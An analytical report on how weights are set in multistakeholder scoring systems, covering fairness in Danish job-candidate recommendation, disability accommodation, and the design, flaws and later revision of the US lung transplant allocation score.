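For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) asked stakeholders what they considered fair. They studied Jobindex, which runs Denmark's largest job portal. Its software compares a job advert with more than 160,000 CVs and suggests candidates to recruiters, who decide whom to contact. The 40 interviewees were 26 Jobindex employees (10 of them recruiters), 9 job seekers and 5 company representatives. Jobindex also employed Kaya.

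Most interviewees in every group agreed that qualifications should come first and that age, gender or origin shouldn't matter. Their other wishes differed. Several job seekers wanted companies to explain rejections, and some wanted clearer adverts so they wouldn't waste time on unsuitable jobs. Two sales managers wanted small companies to get candidates as good as those well-known companies get.

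Some of these wishes conflicted. Two job seekers thought personality should not count, while a sales manager and a company representative valued cultural fit. One job seeker supported equal quotas for different groups, but two others worried that strict quotas would exclude qualified people. One of those two also thought a short list of candidates could be very unfair, but accepted that a company can't spend a month screening 100 people. A recruiter admitted that they would probably get distracted around the twentieth CV.

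Employees also reported that some companies did not want women with small children or women who might soon take maternity leave. Giving this preference even a small weight would build discrimination into the score. Someone has to decide which of the stakeholders' objectives are legitimate before balancing them, and weighting does not help with that decision.

Kaya and Bogers did not measure how much any group would gain or lose if the software changed, but they identified a suitable measure, conditional demographic parity, which requires that qualified people from different groups have the same chance of selection. For disabled candidates, much depends on how "qualified" is defined. A blind accountant may be qualified only if the employer provides a screen reader. Kaya and Bogers leave open who should decide this. Their study also includes little about disabled job seekers. Of 246 people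 who answered the recruitment survey, 74 had experienced unfair treatment while looking for work, but the list of suspected causes did not include disability.

### A separate ranking for each stakeholder

The July 2026 framework in *From Skill Extraction to Multistakeholder Recommendation* draws on the Danish interviews and keeps the stakeholders' objectives separate for longer. Software first turns a candidate's CV or chatbot conversation into a profile. Three software agents then each rank the possible matches. The candidate agent ranks them by skills, preferences, location and whether the work is remote. The company agent ranks them by how well the person fits the role, and the regulator agent ranks them to promote proportional representation for protected groups. A voting rule combines the three rankings.

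Unlike the Villafranca score, this design formally includes a job seeker's preferences. An evaluator can also calculate what each stakeholder gives up by comparing its agent's ideal ranking with the combined ranking. But nobody has yet tested the complete framework, so there are no measured trade-offs.

The framework does not specify a voting rule. Rules that compare options in pairs favour matches that a majority of the agents prefer. The Borda count, which awards points for each position in a ranking, tends to give more influence to niche objectives. Whoever chooses the rule and the agents' voting weights would have much the same control as someone who sets the weights in a weighted sum.

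Under a rule that compares options in pairs, a job that the candidate and company agents both rank first beats every other job by two to one, even if the regulator agent ranks it last because it offers no accommodation. Under the Borda count, it could lose to a job that all three agents rank fairly high. The framework adds hard constraints, which the agents' preferences can't outweigh. A profile with missing or contradictory information can't go forward, and if a set of recommendations crosses a fairness threshold, the system tries again with different settings. A threshold for group representation might not catch a single job that a particular candidate can't do. To catch it, the system would need to know the candidate's own requirements and treat them as binding.

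### Accommodation as a right or a criterion

Accommodation is a legal duty for employers, but giving it a weight treats it as one desirable feature among several. The EU's Employment Equality Directive of 2000 requires employers to make the adjustments that a particular disabled person needs to get a job, do it or advance in it, unless the burden would be disproportionate. Sberna (2026), in *Disabilità e lavoro*, describes this duty of reasonable accommodation as the central mechanism for ensuring substantive equality in the labour market.

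The EU's AI Act does not settle how matching software should handle the duty. In *Dal non discriminare al capacitare*, an article on algorithmic management and disability, Di Carluccio (2026) finds that the Act is not enough on its own to establish a positive obligation, but argues that existing law, properly interpreted, already supports a shift from avoiding discrimination to enabling disabled people. Di Carluccio also identifies obstacles, including an uneven division of liability between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them.

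The case for a floor is that some disabled people cannot do a job at all without certain adjustments, yet a weighted sum lets the job's other merits make up for their absence, as with job D in the invented example. A weight also treats compliance with the law as a merit, so an employer that refuses to meet its obligations only gets a lower score.

INAPP's *Servizi dedicati al collocamento mirato in considerazione delle recenti linee guida* (2025), a conference programme from an Italian public research institute, lists a session on remote work as a possible reasonable accommodation. The formula behind the Villafranca training data gives a company a bonus for remote work whoever the candidate is. But remote work may be the only way for someone who can't travel to do the job, while someone who wants to work alongside colleagues may not value it at all.

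The case for a graded score is that accommodation varies in quality and the legal duty to provide it has limits. A large company can afford changes that would be a disproportionate burden on a small one. A strict floor could also leave a job seeker in a small town with no recommendations, even though she would rather see an imperfect job and negotiate accommodations.

A more serious problem with a floor is that a database records what a company already has, whereas the duty covers what it must provide when somebody needs it. A company that has never employed a wheelchair user may have no ramp, but the law may require it to install one. If the software excluded every company without a ramp, the employers that had done least would receive the fewest requests to change. They could also blame the centre for sending them no candidates to fill their quota. Giving these companies a low score instead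 of excluding them has the same effect to a lesser degree.

This objection applies to a floor on a company's past record, but much less to a floor on an individual's needs. The centre could ask each job seeker which adjustments she can't work without, and remove a company only if it could not or would not provide them. If the answer was unknown, the account manager could call the company instead of entering a zero. The centre could then use a graded criterion to compare how well the remaining jobs would suit her. This would let her rule out unworkable jobs without dictating the rest of the ranking, and she could waive a requirement if she wanted to see more vacancies. The calls would use up some of the time the software saves.

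## Choosing the weights for lung transplants in the United States

The score that ranks American patients for donor lungs has a much fuller public record than the Villafranca software. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the country's rules for sharing out organs, designed the score between 2019 and 2021. Its lung committee, volunteers who were mostly transplant professionals, invited the public to compare the criteria, requested simulations of ten sets of weights and published minutes of its debates. Outsiders can therefore trace most of the weights to the people who chose them.

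### The old rules and their inferred weights

The old rules had no stated weights. When lungs from an adult donor became available, a computer sorted the waiting patients into 36 classes by distance, age and blood type, and ranked them by medical priority only within each class. Distance came first, so everyone in the nearest zone, which reached 250 nautical miles from the donor's hospital, ranked above everyone outside it. The lung allocation score measured medical priority from 0 to 100. It combined a patient's expected survival over the next year without a transplant and with one, and counted the first twice as heavily. A higher score could not make up for being in a farther zone, so a patient 251 miles away who had a score of 90 and was likely to die soon ranked below a patient two miles nearer with a score of 30.

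Staff told the committee that they could still uncover the value judgements built into these rules, according to OPTN (2020) minutes of 7 October. The technique was revealed preference analysis, which economists use to infer what people value from what they choose. Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, applied it to the choices of a computer program. They took 6,466 ranked lists for adult donors from 2018, with an average of 402 patients on each, and assumed that every patient had a hidden score:

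V = a × medical priority − b × distance + c × blood type match − d × child under 12

In their model, a rank-ordered logit, each patient's chance of coming first is proportional to e^V. The same rule then applies to the remaining patients for second place, and so on down the list. The analysts look for the values of a, b, c and d that make the real lists most probable. To compare the criteria, they multiply each coefficient by the largest difference between patients in the data on that criterion.

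| Criterion | Effect on the score | Widest difference | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 0.007 per nautical mile | 4,415 miles | 30.9 | 81% |
| Medical priority | 0.040 per point | 96 points | 3.8 | 10% |
| Blood type | 2.016 for a type identical to the donor's | Identical or not | 2.0 | 5% |
| Age | 1.601 for being 12 or older | 12 or not | 1.6 | 4% |

The 81% depends heavily on the 4,415 miles. When the analysts limited the distance to 500 miles, proximity's share fell to about 35%, according to the OPTN (2020) minutes of 8 October. Staff still used 81% as the baseline for judging new weights, which made the old rules appear to give proximity more weight than they did among the patients most likely to get the lungs.

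The inferred score also departs from the rules it summarises. Its rankings correlate with the real ones at more than 0.9, but Stewart and colleagues give an example in which the two disagree. One patient is 200 miles away with a medical priority of 50, and another is 251 miles away with a priority of 90. The old rules put the nearer patient first. The inferred score gives the nearer patient 1.608 points and the sicker one 2.851, because a weighted sum lets high medical priority make up for greater distance, which the zones ruled out.

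### How the pairwise comparison method works

To find new weights, the OPTN used the pairwise comparison method (AHP). It asked about six criteria:

- medical urgency, meaning how soon a patient is likely to die without a transplant
- survival after the transplant
- biological disadvantage, which makes a patient hard to match because of blood type, height or antibodies
- being under 18
- having donated an organ while alive
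- placement efficiency, which mainly means a short distance between donor and patient

Six criteria make 15 pairs. For each pair, participants say which criterion matters more and by how much, on a scale from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme difference).

Suppose a respondent comparing three criteria considers urgency and later survival equally important, rates urgency 6 times as important as efficiency, and rates later survival 3 times as important as efficiency. The analyst enters these answers in a grid, with the reverse comparisons as fractions. She then calculates each row's geometric mean by multiplying its three numbers and taking the cube root. Each criterion's weight is its row's mean divided by the sum of all three means.

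| | Urgency | Later survival | Efficiency | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.82 | 50% |
| Later survival | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.44 | 40% |
| Efficiency | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.38 | 10% |

(Thomas Saaty, who invented the method, used a matrix calculation called the principal eigenvector. With three criteria it gives the same weights.)

The respondent called urgency and later survival equally important, but their weights come out at 50% and 40%. Her answers are slightly inconsistent, since two equally important criteria should both beat efficiency by the same factor, and the calculated weights are a compromise between them. The committee had a similar result when it repeated the exercise on 23 October 2020. According to the OPTN (2020) minutes of that meeting, some members had tried to weight urgency and later survival equally and others had aimed for 1.5 to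 1, but the result was 2.2 to 1. Staff explained that the calculation uses all the comparisons at once.

The exercise also asked whether urgency mattered more than efficiency without saying how many days of life were at stake against how many miles, a fault that swing weighting is meant to avoid. Staff worked out the trade-offs afterwards, and the OPTN (2020) minutes of 21 October list them. One day less of expected survival on the waiting list was worth 1.2 miles of distance under the weights inferred from the old rules, 27 miles under the public's answers, and 47 miles under the committee's first set of answers. One member found the figures unsettling and would have answered differently if the questions had included numbers. Staff had considered a method that asks people to choose between detailed cases, but thought it worked less well with patients. Even the simpler exercise distressed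 some patients, who felt they were playing God.

### Who answered, and what they wanted

The public exercise ran from August to 1 October 2020 and drew 196 participants. According to OPTN (2020) minutes of 15 October, 44% worked at transplant hospitals, 31% were patients, 9% worked for organ procurement organisations (which recover organs from donors and arrange their delivery) and the rest were mostly other professionals. The 57 people counted as patients included relatives and donors. Two-thirds were transplant recipients or recipients' relatives, and only 17%, or about ten people, were waiting for a transplant or related to someone who was. Many of the patients came from the Washington area because a committee member there had encouraged them to take part. Staff said that the exercise was not an opinion survey and that informed answers mattered more than a large sample.

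Most groups put children and survival after transplant near the top, urgency and biological disadvantage in the middle, and prior donors and efficiency at the bottom. Procurement staff instead ranked prior donors first, gave efficiency more weight than other groups did, and put biological disadvantage last. The minutes suggest they had practical reasons, since staff may have to send samples across the country to test hard-to-match patients, and kidney rules already favour prior donors. Only about 18 procurement staff took part, so if the analysts counted every respondent equally, as is usual, this group had 9% of the vote on a criterion that largely describes its own work.

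The public's exact weights are hard to establish. The main account, Miller and Alcorn's (2021) briefing for the OPTN's board, *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, gives about a quarter each for urgency and later survival, 40% for biological disadvantage, 20% for children, 12% for prior donors and 10% for efficiency, which add up to 132%. The exchange rates in the October minutes allow a better estimate. Staff used the same scales to convert the public's and the committee's weights into these rates, and the committee's weights are known, so the public's can be calculated from the rates. This gives about 19% for urgency and 20% for later survival. The minutes also give 22% for children and 10% for efficiency, and the briefing gives 12% for prior donors. That leaves about 17% for biological disadvantage, which fits its middling rank.

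The table compares this estimate with the final weights and with the committee's own answers, which come from the OPTN (2020) minutes of 17 September and 19 November.

| Criterion | Public (estimated) | Committee, September 2020 | Committee, October 2020 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting-list survival (urgency) | 19% | 28% | 29% | 25% |
| Survival after transplant | 20% | 10% | 13% | 25% |
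| Biological disadvantage | 17% | 20% | 17% | 15% |
| Patient access: under 18 | 22% | 26% | 31% | 20% |
| Patient access: prior living donor | 12% | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| Placement efficiency | 10% | 9% | 6% | 10% |

The committee first answered in September, before it had seen the public's answers. In October its members debated the criteria pair by pair and then answered again. They preferred urgency to efficiency by 14 votes to 1, with one member calling them equal, although some had strong concerns about distance. A member whose hospital had lost a transplant team in a plane crash said that having to fly affected the hospital's decisions. Others feared that long flights would put small programmes out of business. Efficiency's weight still fell to 6% in the second exercise. Staff pointed out that at this weight, 15 points of the old medical priority score would be enough to send a pair of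 lungs across the country, and they doubted that the committee wanted that.

### What the rating scales decide

The final score is a weighted sum that runs from 0 to 100. Biological disadvantage can add up to 15 points, 5 each for blood type, height and antibodies. Efficiency can add up to 10, with 5 for travel costs and 5 for other effects of distance. A patient under 18 gets 20 points, which is more than efficiency can add, so a child anywhere in the country outranks an otherwise identical adult in the donor's own hospital.

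The scale for urgency is a curve. The committee reasoned that one day is a quarter of the remaining time for someone with four days to live, but 1% for someone with 100 days. In an informal poll, no members wanted a straight line, five wanted a shallow curve and four a steep one, so staff drew one in between. On the final curve, a patient expected to survive 325 days without a transplant gets 0.44 of the 25 points, and one expected to survive 247 days gets 1.9. Most adults on the list fall between 325 and 365 days, so urgency adds less than half a point to their scores despite its stated weight of 25%. It has little effect on how these patients rank against each other, but it can lift the few sickest patients above nearly everyone.

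The score for survival after transplant rises in a straight line, on the principle that every extra day of life is worth the same. The committee first planned to count only the first year, but extended the period to five years because about 90% of recipients survive the first, so a one-year measure hardly separates them. The five-year prediction is about as weak as the one-year prediction. Its C-statistic, the chance of correctly predicting which of two patients will live longer, is 59.3%, compared with 60.6% for one year and 50% for guessing. According to the OPTN (2021) minutes of 31 March, the change also moved younger adults up the list, because predicted survival differs more between ages in the five-year model.

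Extending the post-transplant scale from one year to five changed what "equal weights" meant, although the committee went on calling the ratio 1 to 1. In October 2020, staff had told the committee that this ratio would give a day of survival before a transplant the same value as a day after it. That was true when both scales were linear and covered one year. In the final score, 25 points cover one year on the waiting list but five years after the transplant, so on average a day on the list counts as much as five days afterwards. Because of the curve, the rate is about seven to one for patients with less than 247 days to live.

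For biological disadvantage, the committee measured blood type, height and antibodies alike by the share of donors a patient can't accept. Miller and Alcorn write that this moves the discussion from ethics to "objective and measurable medical criteria". The share of unsuitable donors is measurable, but the steepness of the curve that turns it into points is not. The committee chose a steep one because it cared most about patients with almost no possible donors. As a result, patients with blood type O, who can accept only about half of donors, get well under half of the five points. Members had seen this problem coming. In October they had voted 13 to 1 to give blood type a separate scale, but in November they accepted the staff's argument that being hard to match is the same disadvantage whatever the cause. (The OPTN had to correct the blood type points after the score came into use.)

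The scale for age has only two values, 20 points or none. Several members struggled to justify choosing a 17-year-old over a 19-year-old who was close to death. The committee kept the sharp cutoff partly because federal law singles out patients under 18 and partly because it had no clinical evidence to support a sliding scale.

### The simulations

The first simulations tested four deliberately different sets of weights, including one with 40% for efficiency and one with 40% for biological disadvantage. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) then helped narrow the range. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*. They set targets for the results and had software search for weights that would meet them, whereas the usual procedure is to pick weights and simulate the results.

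The researchers set a limit on the median distance that lungs travel, found the weights that gave the fewest waiting-list deaths within it, and repeated this for other limits. The resulting curve bends where efficiency has a weight of about 10%. Below that weight, lungs travelled farther but few additional patients survived, while above it deaths rose quickly. For blood type, they compared 10,000 random sets of weights. A heavier weight on biological disadvantage helped patients with type O, but too heavy a weight widened the gaps between blood groups. This supported a weight of only 5% for blood type.

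The curves showed little further benefit to children above a weight of 15%, but the committee chose 20% because the simulations might overstate how often hospitals accept the organs they are offered. The researchers also used data from 2009 to 2011.

The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR) ran the second round of simulations with data from more recent patients. It held the weights for children, prior donors and biological disadvantage constant. Three versions weighted urgency and later survival equally, and three gave urgency twice as much weight.

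| Weights | Waiting-list deaths | Died within two years of transplant | Median distance (nautical miles) | Lungs expected to fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.38% | 195 | 81.3% |
| Equal, efficiency 10% (chosen) | 260 | 23.44% | 353 | 79.0% |
| Equal, efficiency 15% | 269 | 23.64% | 283 | 73.1% |
| Equal, efficiency 20% | 280 | 24.08% | 236 | 69.4% |
| Urgency doubled, efficiency 10% | 231 | 23.71% | 345 | 78.2% |
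| Urgency doubled, efficiency 15% | 236 | 24.07% | 288 | 73.5% |
| Urgency doubled, efficiency 20% | 247 | 23.86% | 245 | 70.6% |

All six versions cut waiting-list deaths by at least 36%, so abandoning the zones mattered much more than the choice among the versions. Deaths after transplant hardly changed. The median distance lungs travelled rose under all six, but the share expected to go by air fell. The old rules treated every patient within 250 miles alike, whereas the new score gives extra points to patients within driving distance and sends lungs long distances mainly for the sickest.

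Some patients would wait longer. In the simulations, transplant rates rose for children and the most urgent patients but fell for people over 50 and those who were less ill (OPTN 2021, minutes of 10 June). The simulations also left out antibodies because hospitals had not reported enough data on them, so nobody could test the 5% weight meant to help patients whose antibodies rule out most donors.

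### Why the committee accepted more waiting-list deaths

On 17 June 2021 the committee had to choose between weightings associated with 260 and 231 deaths. The OPTN (2021) minutes of that meeting record that members disagreed. Those who wanted to double the weight on urgency distrusted the predictions of later survival, which ignored coronary disease, for example, because the OPTN did not collect data on it. One of them had originally favoured equal weights but changed sides because of this distrust.

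Supporters of equal weights for urgency and post-transplant survival argued that patients should get as much life as possible from the available lungs. The patients who gained most from doubling urgency's weight also had the poorest prospects after a transplant. The committee's chair cited the "fair innings" principle, which holds that people who have lived fewer years have a stronger claim to more, and equal weights did more for the young. Federal regulations require the best use of donated organs, and the public had wanted more weight on post-transplant survival. The committee settled on equal weights and then chose 10% for efficiency, since a higher figure would have reduced the weight on both kinds of survival.

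Miller and Alcorn give another reason for the board's choice, that equal weights produced the best combined survival before and after transplant. Their table does not support this. Compared with doubling urgency, equal weights led to 29 more deaths on the waiting list and lowered the death rate after transplant by 0.27 percentage points. A reduction that small would prevent 29 deaths only among about 10,700 recipients, roughly four years of American lung transplants at the time, and the first round of simulations covered two years (OPTN 2021, minutes of 18 February). The reduction may also be noise, because with efficiency weighted at 20%, equal weights raised the death rate after transplant. The increase in waiting-list deaths was more consistent, at 29 to 33 in all three comparisons.

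A better defence of the committee's choice is that the committee was counting years of life. The simulation could follow recipients for only two years, while the score uses predicted survival over five, so the simulation would miss much of the benefit of choosing patients who live longer. But that benefit depends on a prediction with a C-statistic of 59.3%, and the committee had no simulation showing how large the benefit would be.

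### How far the public decided

The final weights are closer to the public's than to the committee's. Moving 11 percentage points between criteria would turn the public's estimated weights into the final ones, compared with 17 for the committee's October weights. Efficiency has the 10% that the public gave it, and children have nearly the public's figure instead of the committee's 31%. The public's views most clearly affected the weight for later survival. In both of its exercises, the committee had weighted urgency more than twice as heavily as later survival, but the public had weighted the two about equally, and committee members cited this when they settled on a 1-to-1 ratio.

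Staff had told committee members that they weren't bound by these results, and the committee departed from them on priority for prior organ donors. The public gave this criterion a weight of about 12%. In October 2020, ten committee members voted to drop it because people who have donated an organ very rarely need a lung and some prior donors felt uncomfortable about going ahead of sicker patients. The committee kept it at 5%, after the OPTN's ethics committee supported priority for prior donors.

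Miller and Alcorn also make the public's role look larger than it was. They say that two of the first four simulations came closest to the preferences in the pairwise exercise. The November minutes show that these simulations started from the committee's answers, including 31% for children and 6% for efficiency.

The public had even less say over the scales. Participants compared six criteria that the OPTN had already chosen, and they judged survival one year after transplant rather than five years. Some asked for a longer period in the comment box, and the committee agreed. But nobody asked participants how steep the curves should be, even though the curves determine how many of the 25 points for urgency a typical patient gets.

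The committee voted 13 to 0 to publish the proposal, and the OPTN invited comments in August and September 2021. Some commenters wanted less weight on later survival because the predictions were poor, and others wanted more for prior donors or efficiency. Most supported the plan and asked for careful monitoring (OPTN 2021, minutes of 21 October). The committee changed some details of the exceptions procedure but none of the weights, and the board approved the score in December.

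## The lung score in use, and who changed it

The new lung score took effect on 9 March 2023. Since then fewer patients have died while waiting, but lungs travel much farther, and the organisations that place them have to deal with more hospitals. In *Lung Continuous Distribution Six Month Monitoring Report*, Weiss and Weibel (2023) compared the first six months under the new score with the last six months under the old rules.

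| | Old rules | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-only transplants | 1,387 | 1,543 |
| Patients who left the list because they died or became too sick | 111 | 82 |
| The same, per 100 patient-years of waiting | 23 | 17 |
| Median distance from donor to transplant hospital (nautical miles) | 195 | 353 |
| Median number of transplant programmes offered the lungs | 4 | 10 |
| Median place on the list of the patient who got them | 8 | 15 |

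The two distances exactly match those in the 2021 simulations. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the OPTN, reports in *Lung Transplant Rate Increases by 16 Percent* that the mortality rate fell 29% over the first full year, less than the 40% drop in deaths in the simulations. The score is not responsible for all of the improvement, because surgeons carried out 11% more transplants in the first six months, and extra donor lungs would have saved lives under the old rules too. HRSA's *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy* shows no change in survival six months after a transplant.

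The Lung Committee discussed the two-year monitoring report on 8 May 2025. According to the OPTN minutes, its vice chair was encouraged that the committee was meeting its original goals. But patients with diseases of the lung's blood vessels were more likely to die or become too sick for a transplant while waiting, even after reviewers granted them extra points. The minutes suggest that the score may measure urgency badly for this group. Patients with blood type O, a much larger group, had already lost out for a different reason.

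### The blood type O error

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, while type O lungs suit patients of every type. The score was supposed to compensate type O patients for this disadvantage. Yet Weiss and Weibel found that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601 in the first six months, while transplants for everyone else rose by 27%. Type O patients' share of transplants dropped from 47% to 39%, although they made up about half of the waiting list.

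The old rules had protected these patients by offering lungs first, within each zone, to patients with the donor's own blood type. The score replaced that priority with very few points. The table shows the original points out of 100 and those that replaced them on 27 September 2023.

| Patient's blood type | Original points | Points after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| O | 0.455 | 5 |
| B | 0.244 | 2.238 |
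| A | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 0 | 0 |

Blood type had a stated weight of 5% in both periods. But on the committee's steep curve, a type O patient got only 9% of the points available for blood type and scored 0.41 points more than a type A patient. After the repair, the difference was 4.7 points. The published percentages did not show that the first score failed type O patients or that the repaired one helped them.

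The committee had not expected the problem because its simulation wrongly let type O patients receive lungs from donors of every blood type, which roughly doubled the supply open to them. They therefore seemed to do well with hardly any points, and the 2021 results predicted that their transplant rate would rise. The software that matches real organs did screen out incompatible donors, as HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* explains, so the error put nobody at risk of a mismatched lung. But the committee had used the faulty forecast to choose the points.

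The routine three-month monitoring report, in July 2023, showed that transplants for type O patients had fallen from 308 to 276, and a check of the simulation then revealed the missing screen. Researchers at the SRTR and MIT modelled new points, and the OPTN's board approved them on 22 September. The change gave blood type its own scale, as committee members had first wanted.

Lyden, Valapour and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type*, measured the effect of the repair. All are affiliated with the SRTR, which had run the faulty simulation. They compared 2,803 adults on the waiting list in the six and a half months before the repair with 2,759 in the six and a half months after it, adjusting for urgency, predicted survival after transplant, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the repair, type O patients received transplants at 40%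 of the rate of comparable type A patients. Afterwards they received them at 52% of that pre-repair type A rate, an increase of 29% (95% confidence interval 13 to 47%).

Lyden and colleagues estimated that if the new points had applied from the start, with the same total number of transplants, they would have moved lungs between groups without saving lives overall. About 58 more transplants would have gone to type O patients and 58 fewer to patients with types A and B. About five fewer type O patients would have died and about five more of the others, leaving the total at about 105 deaths. The case for the repair therefore rests on fairness between patients, though Lyden and colleagues caution that the estimate is exploratory.

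The repair also narrowed the gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients, although nobody had changed the points for height. A patient 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall before the repair, and at 1.42 times the rate afterwards. Lyden and colleagues warn that changing any one scale or weight in a composite score alters the priority of everything else in it, sometimes in a direction people don't expect.

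Type O patients still wait longer than others. In May 2025 the committee heard that about 14.5% of organs from type O donors were going to patients with other blood types. According to the OPTN minutes, it met again on 14 October 2025 to draw up a plan for the board on type O patients' access. Within weeks, the board wanted it to work on efficiency instead.

### Why organs go out of sequence

A procurement organisation is supposed to offer lungs to patients in the order of their scores. When it skips people and places the organ with someone lower down, the OPTN calls this allocation out of sequence. A hospital has an hour to reply to the first notification and then half an hour for each patient, so one committee member calculated that offers to the top 20 patients alone could take 11 hours. Staff who face a long list or a late refusal from a hospital may go straight to a programme they expect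 to accept. Some committee members thought that some out-of-sequence allocation was necessary to stop organs going to waste.

The score probably made the temptation stronger, because it scattered the highest-ranked patients across more hospitals. The median distance also kept growing, to 417 nautical miles in the three months after the blood type repair and about 500 by November 2025. The repair may have contributed. The committee's vice chair pointed out that on the original distance scale, a patient 1,000 miles away still got about 70% of the 10 efficiency points, only about 3 points fewer than a patient next door. The repair raised a type O patient's lead over a type A patient from 0.41 points to 4.7, which was enough to make up for that difference.

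HRSA representatives told the committee in October 2025 that out-of-sequence allocation had risen along with the introduction of the score, and that about 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024. They added that compliance had fallen in the Northeast and Midwest, where the score had changed allocation most, but not in the West, where it had changed little. This regional pattern is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though other differences between regions could also explain it. Some committee members were unconvinced because out-of-sequence allocation had been falling for two months with no change to the score.

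### What the committee advised

In October 2025 the board instructed the Lung Committee to propose changes that would reduce out-of-sequence allocation. By 30 October, according to that day's minutes (OPTN, 2025), the committee was looking at simulations of a higher efficiency weight. The board wanted a proposal by 20 November, whereas the original weights had taken about two years to set.

The committee counted the transplant programmes represented among the first 25 patients, as a rough measure of how complicated an organ is to place. It used this measure because nobody could simulate whether a new score would make procurement staff follow the list, which depends on human behaviour. According to the OPTN minutes of 17 November, the committee considered three packages, each with a new scale for distance.

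| Package | Efficiency points for distance | Efficiency weight | Programmes in the first 25 | Waiting-list mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing score | About 70% at 1,000 miles | 10% | 16 | |
| 1 | Drop to 50% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 18% | 14 | Stable |
| 2 | Drop to 25% between 400 and 1,000 miles | 15% | 14 | Slightly higher, within the margin of error |
| 3 | Full points up to 100 miles, drop to 25% between 400 and 1,000 | 10% | 15 | Beginning to rise |

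All three packages shortened the median journey by about 100 miles. The gain in simplicity was small, at one or two programmes out of 16. Transplant rates barely changed for type O patients but fell slightly for short patients and children under every package. A representative of the SRTR warned that these disadvantages multiply for someone who is both short and type O, and that most people disadvantaged by their height are women. The representative also thought a heavier efficiency weight could backfire, because hospitals would look for other ways to help the patients who had lost access.

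According to the OPTN minutes, the committee's chair said on 13 November that the committee would not endorse any policy that raised deaths on the waiting list. Four days later, 12 members voted to leave the efficiency score unchanged while they monitored the trend, and none voted for a package. The vice chair then asked which package they would choose if the board insisted on acting. Nine members chose the second and three abstained.

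### The emergency change

The board voted 30 to 2 on 20 November to raise the efficiency weight from 10% to 15% as an emergency action. The OPTN (2025) meeting summary reports that the committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the score, but it gives a vote count only for the fallback. The board's resolution set the fallback's weight but did not mention the new distance scale that the committee had paired with it.

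The extra five percentage points for efficiency came from all the other criteria, in proportion to their weights. Urgency and survival after transplant went from 25% each to 23.6%, biological disadvantage from 15% to 14.2%, priority for children from 20% to 18.9% and priority for prior donors from 5% to 4.7%. Efficiency now counts for 59% more than before relative to each of the others. Someone at the 13 November meeting had suggested taking the points only from survival after transplant instead, arguing that this would probably not affect deaths on the waiting list.

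The public proposal that followed does change the scale. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes a single scale based on distance, replacing the two earlier ones for travel costs and other effects of distance, and notes that some of the proposed changes are already in force. The scale could matter more than the weight. Raising the weight to 15% on the old scale would increase the penalty for being 1,000 miles away from about 3 points to 4.5. Keeping the weight at 10% and adopting the committee's second scale would increase it to 7.5, and doing both would increase it to more than 11. A type O patient's lead over a type A patient, now 4.4 points, would then be much smaller than the penalty for that distance. The vice chair had worried that changes to the scale could bring back something like the old zones.

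HRSA took part in the decision as well as supplying data. The 13 February minutes of the OPTN board's executive committee (OPTN, 2026) describe the emergency change as a response to an HRSA directive. HRSA's representatives also argued for a change at the committee's meetings. The 15% figure, however, matches the committee's own fallback.

The committee could only advise, so the board controlled the scheme and didn't need the consent of the committee or of the people who took part in the 2020 public exercise. The board changed an agreed weight deliberately and openly. With blood type, by contrast, the stated weight stayed the same but the results differed from what everyone intended.

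### The arguments for and against

HRSA's strongest argument is that a score can protect patients only if people follow it. A patient with high urgency points gains nothing from them if the lungs go to someone lower on the list. HRSA's representatives said that out-of-sequence allocation had affected one in five organs of all types in the previous year and about 90% of patients on the waiting list. They argued that the law requires an orderly system, that lawsuits were diverting money from patients, and that the simulated rise in mortality was small and partly speculative. They also said that points-based systems are designed to allow adjustments like this one, and that the OPTN could review the change after about two months of data.

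HRSA's own figures, presented to the board on the day of the vote, showed that out-of-sequence lung allocation was already falling back towards its pre-score level. Some board members reasonably wondered whether the improvement would last once the scrutiny faded, but that is at least as good a reason for closer monitoring as for a new weight. One committee member had suggested enforcing the existing rules instead.

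Patient groups objected mainly to how the board had decided. In a letter of 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), supported by 17 other organisations, asked why the board had overridden the unanimous advice of its experts and when the public would have a say. The groups are right that the board rejected the committee's first choice. Their claim that the modelling proves the change will raise mortality is too strong, because the increase under the second package was within the margin of error. But that modelling used the new distance scale, which the board's resolution left out. The committee had seen simulations on the old scales in which a heavier efficiency weight could raise mortality.

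The objection about timing is harder to answer. The board used the emergency procedure to avoid waiting for public comment, but the change did not take effect until May 2026, nearly six months later. The later comment period lasted about six weeks and could have fitted into that gap.

### The public comment and its outcome

The comment period ran from 20 May to 3 July 2026, after the new weights were in force. Many of the comments posted on the last day opposed the change. Several repeated the same paragraphs, because the Lung Transplant Foundation's campaign page, *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026), supplied a sample letter. These comments are better evidence of how many people the campaign could mobilise than of what a typical patient thinks.

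In another comment, Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-typing laboratory, wrote that he saw no modelling for patients whose antibodies rule out most donors. The 2021 simulations had also left these patients out. A network for people with Hermansky-Pudlak syndrome, a rare genetic disease that can scar the lungs, explained that its members often need platelet transfusions, which can cause such antibodies. LifeLink of Florida, a procurement organisation, shared the concern about skipped patients but asked the board to explain why it had not followed the committee. Its executive director, Darren Lahrman, signed the comment and is a member of the board.

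Commenters had little evidence on whether the change was working. According to the OPTN (2026) summary of the board's 5 June meeting, a member asked for public figures on out-of-sequence allocation for each organ so that people could judge the emergency action. HRSA's data lead replied that her team was still building them. Another member reported that no new comments had appeared on the website since 22 May, and HRSA traced this to a fault in the page.

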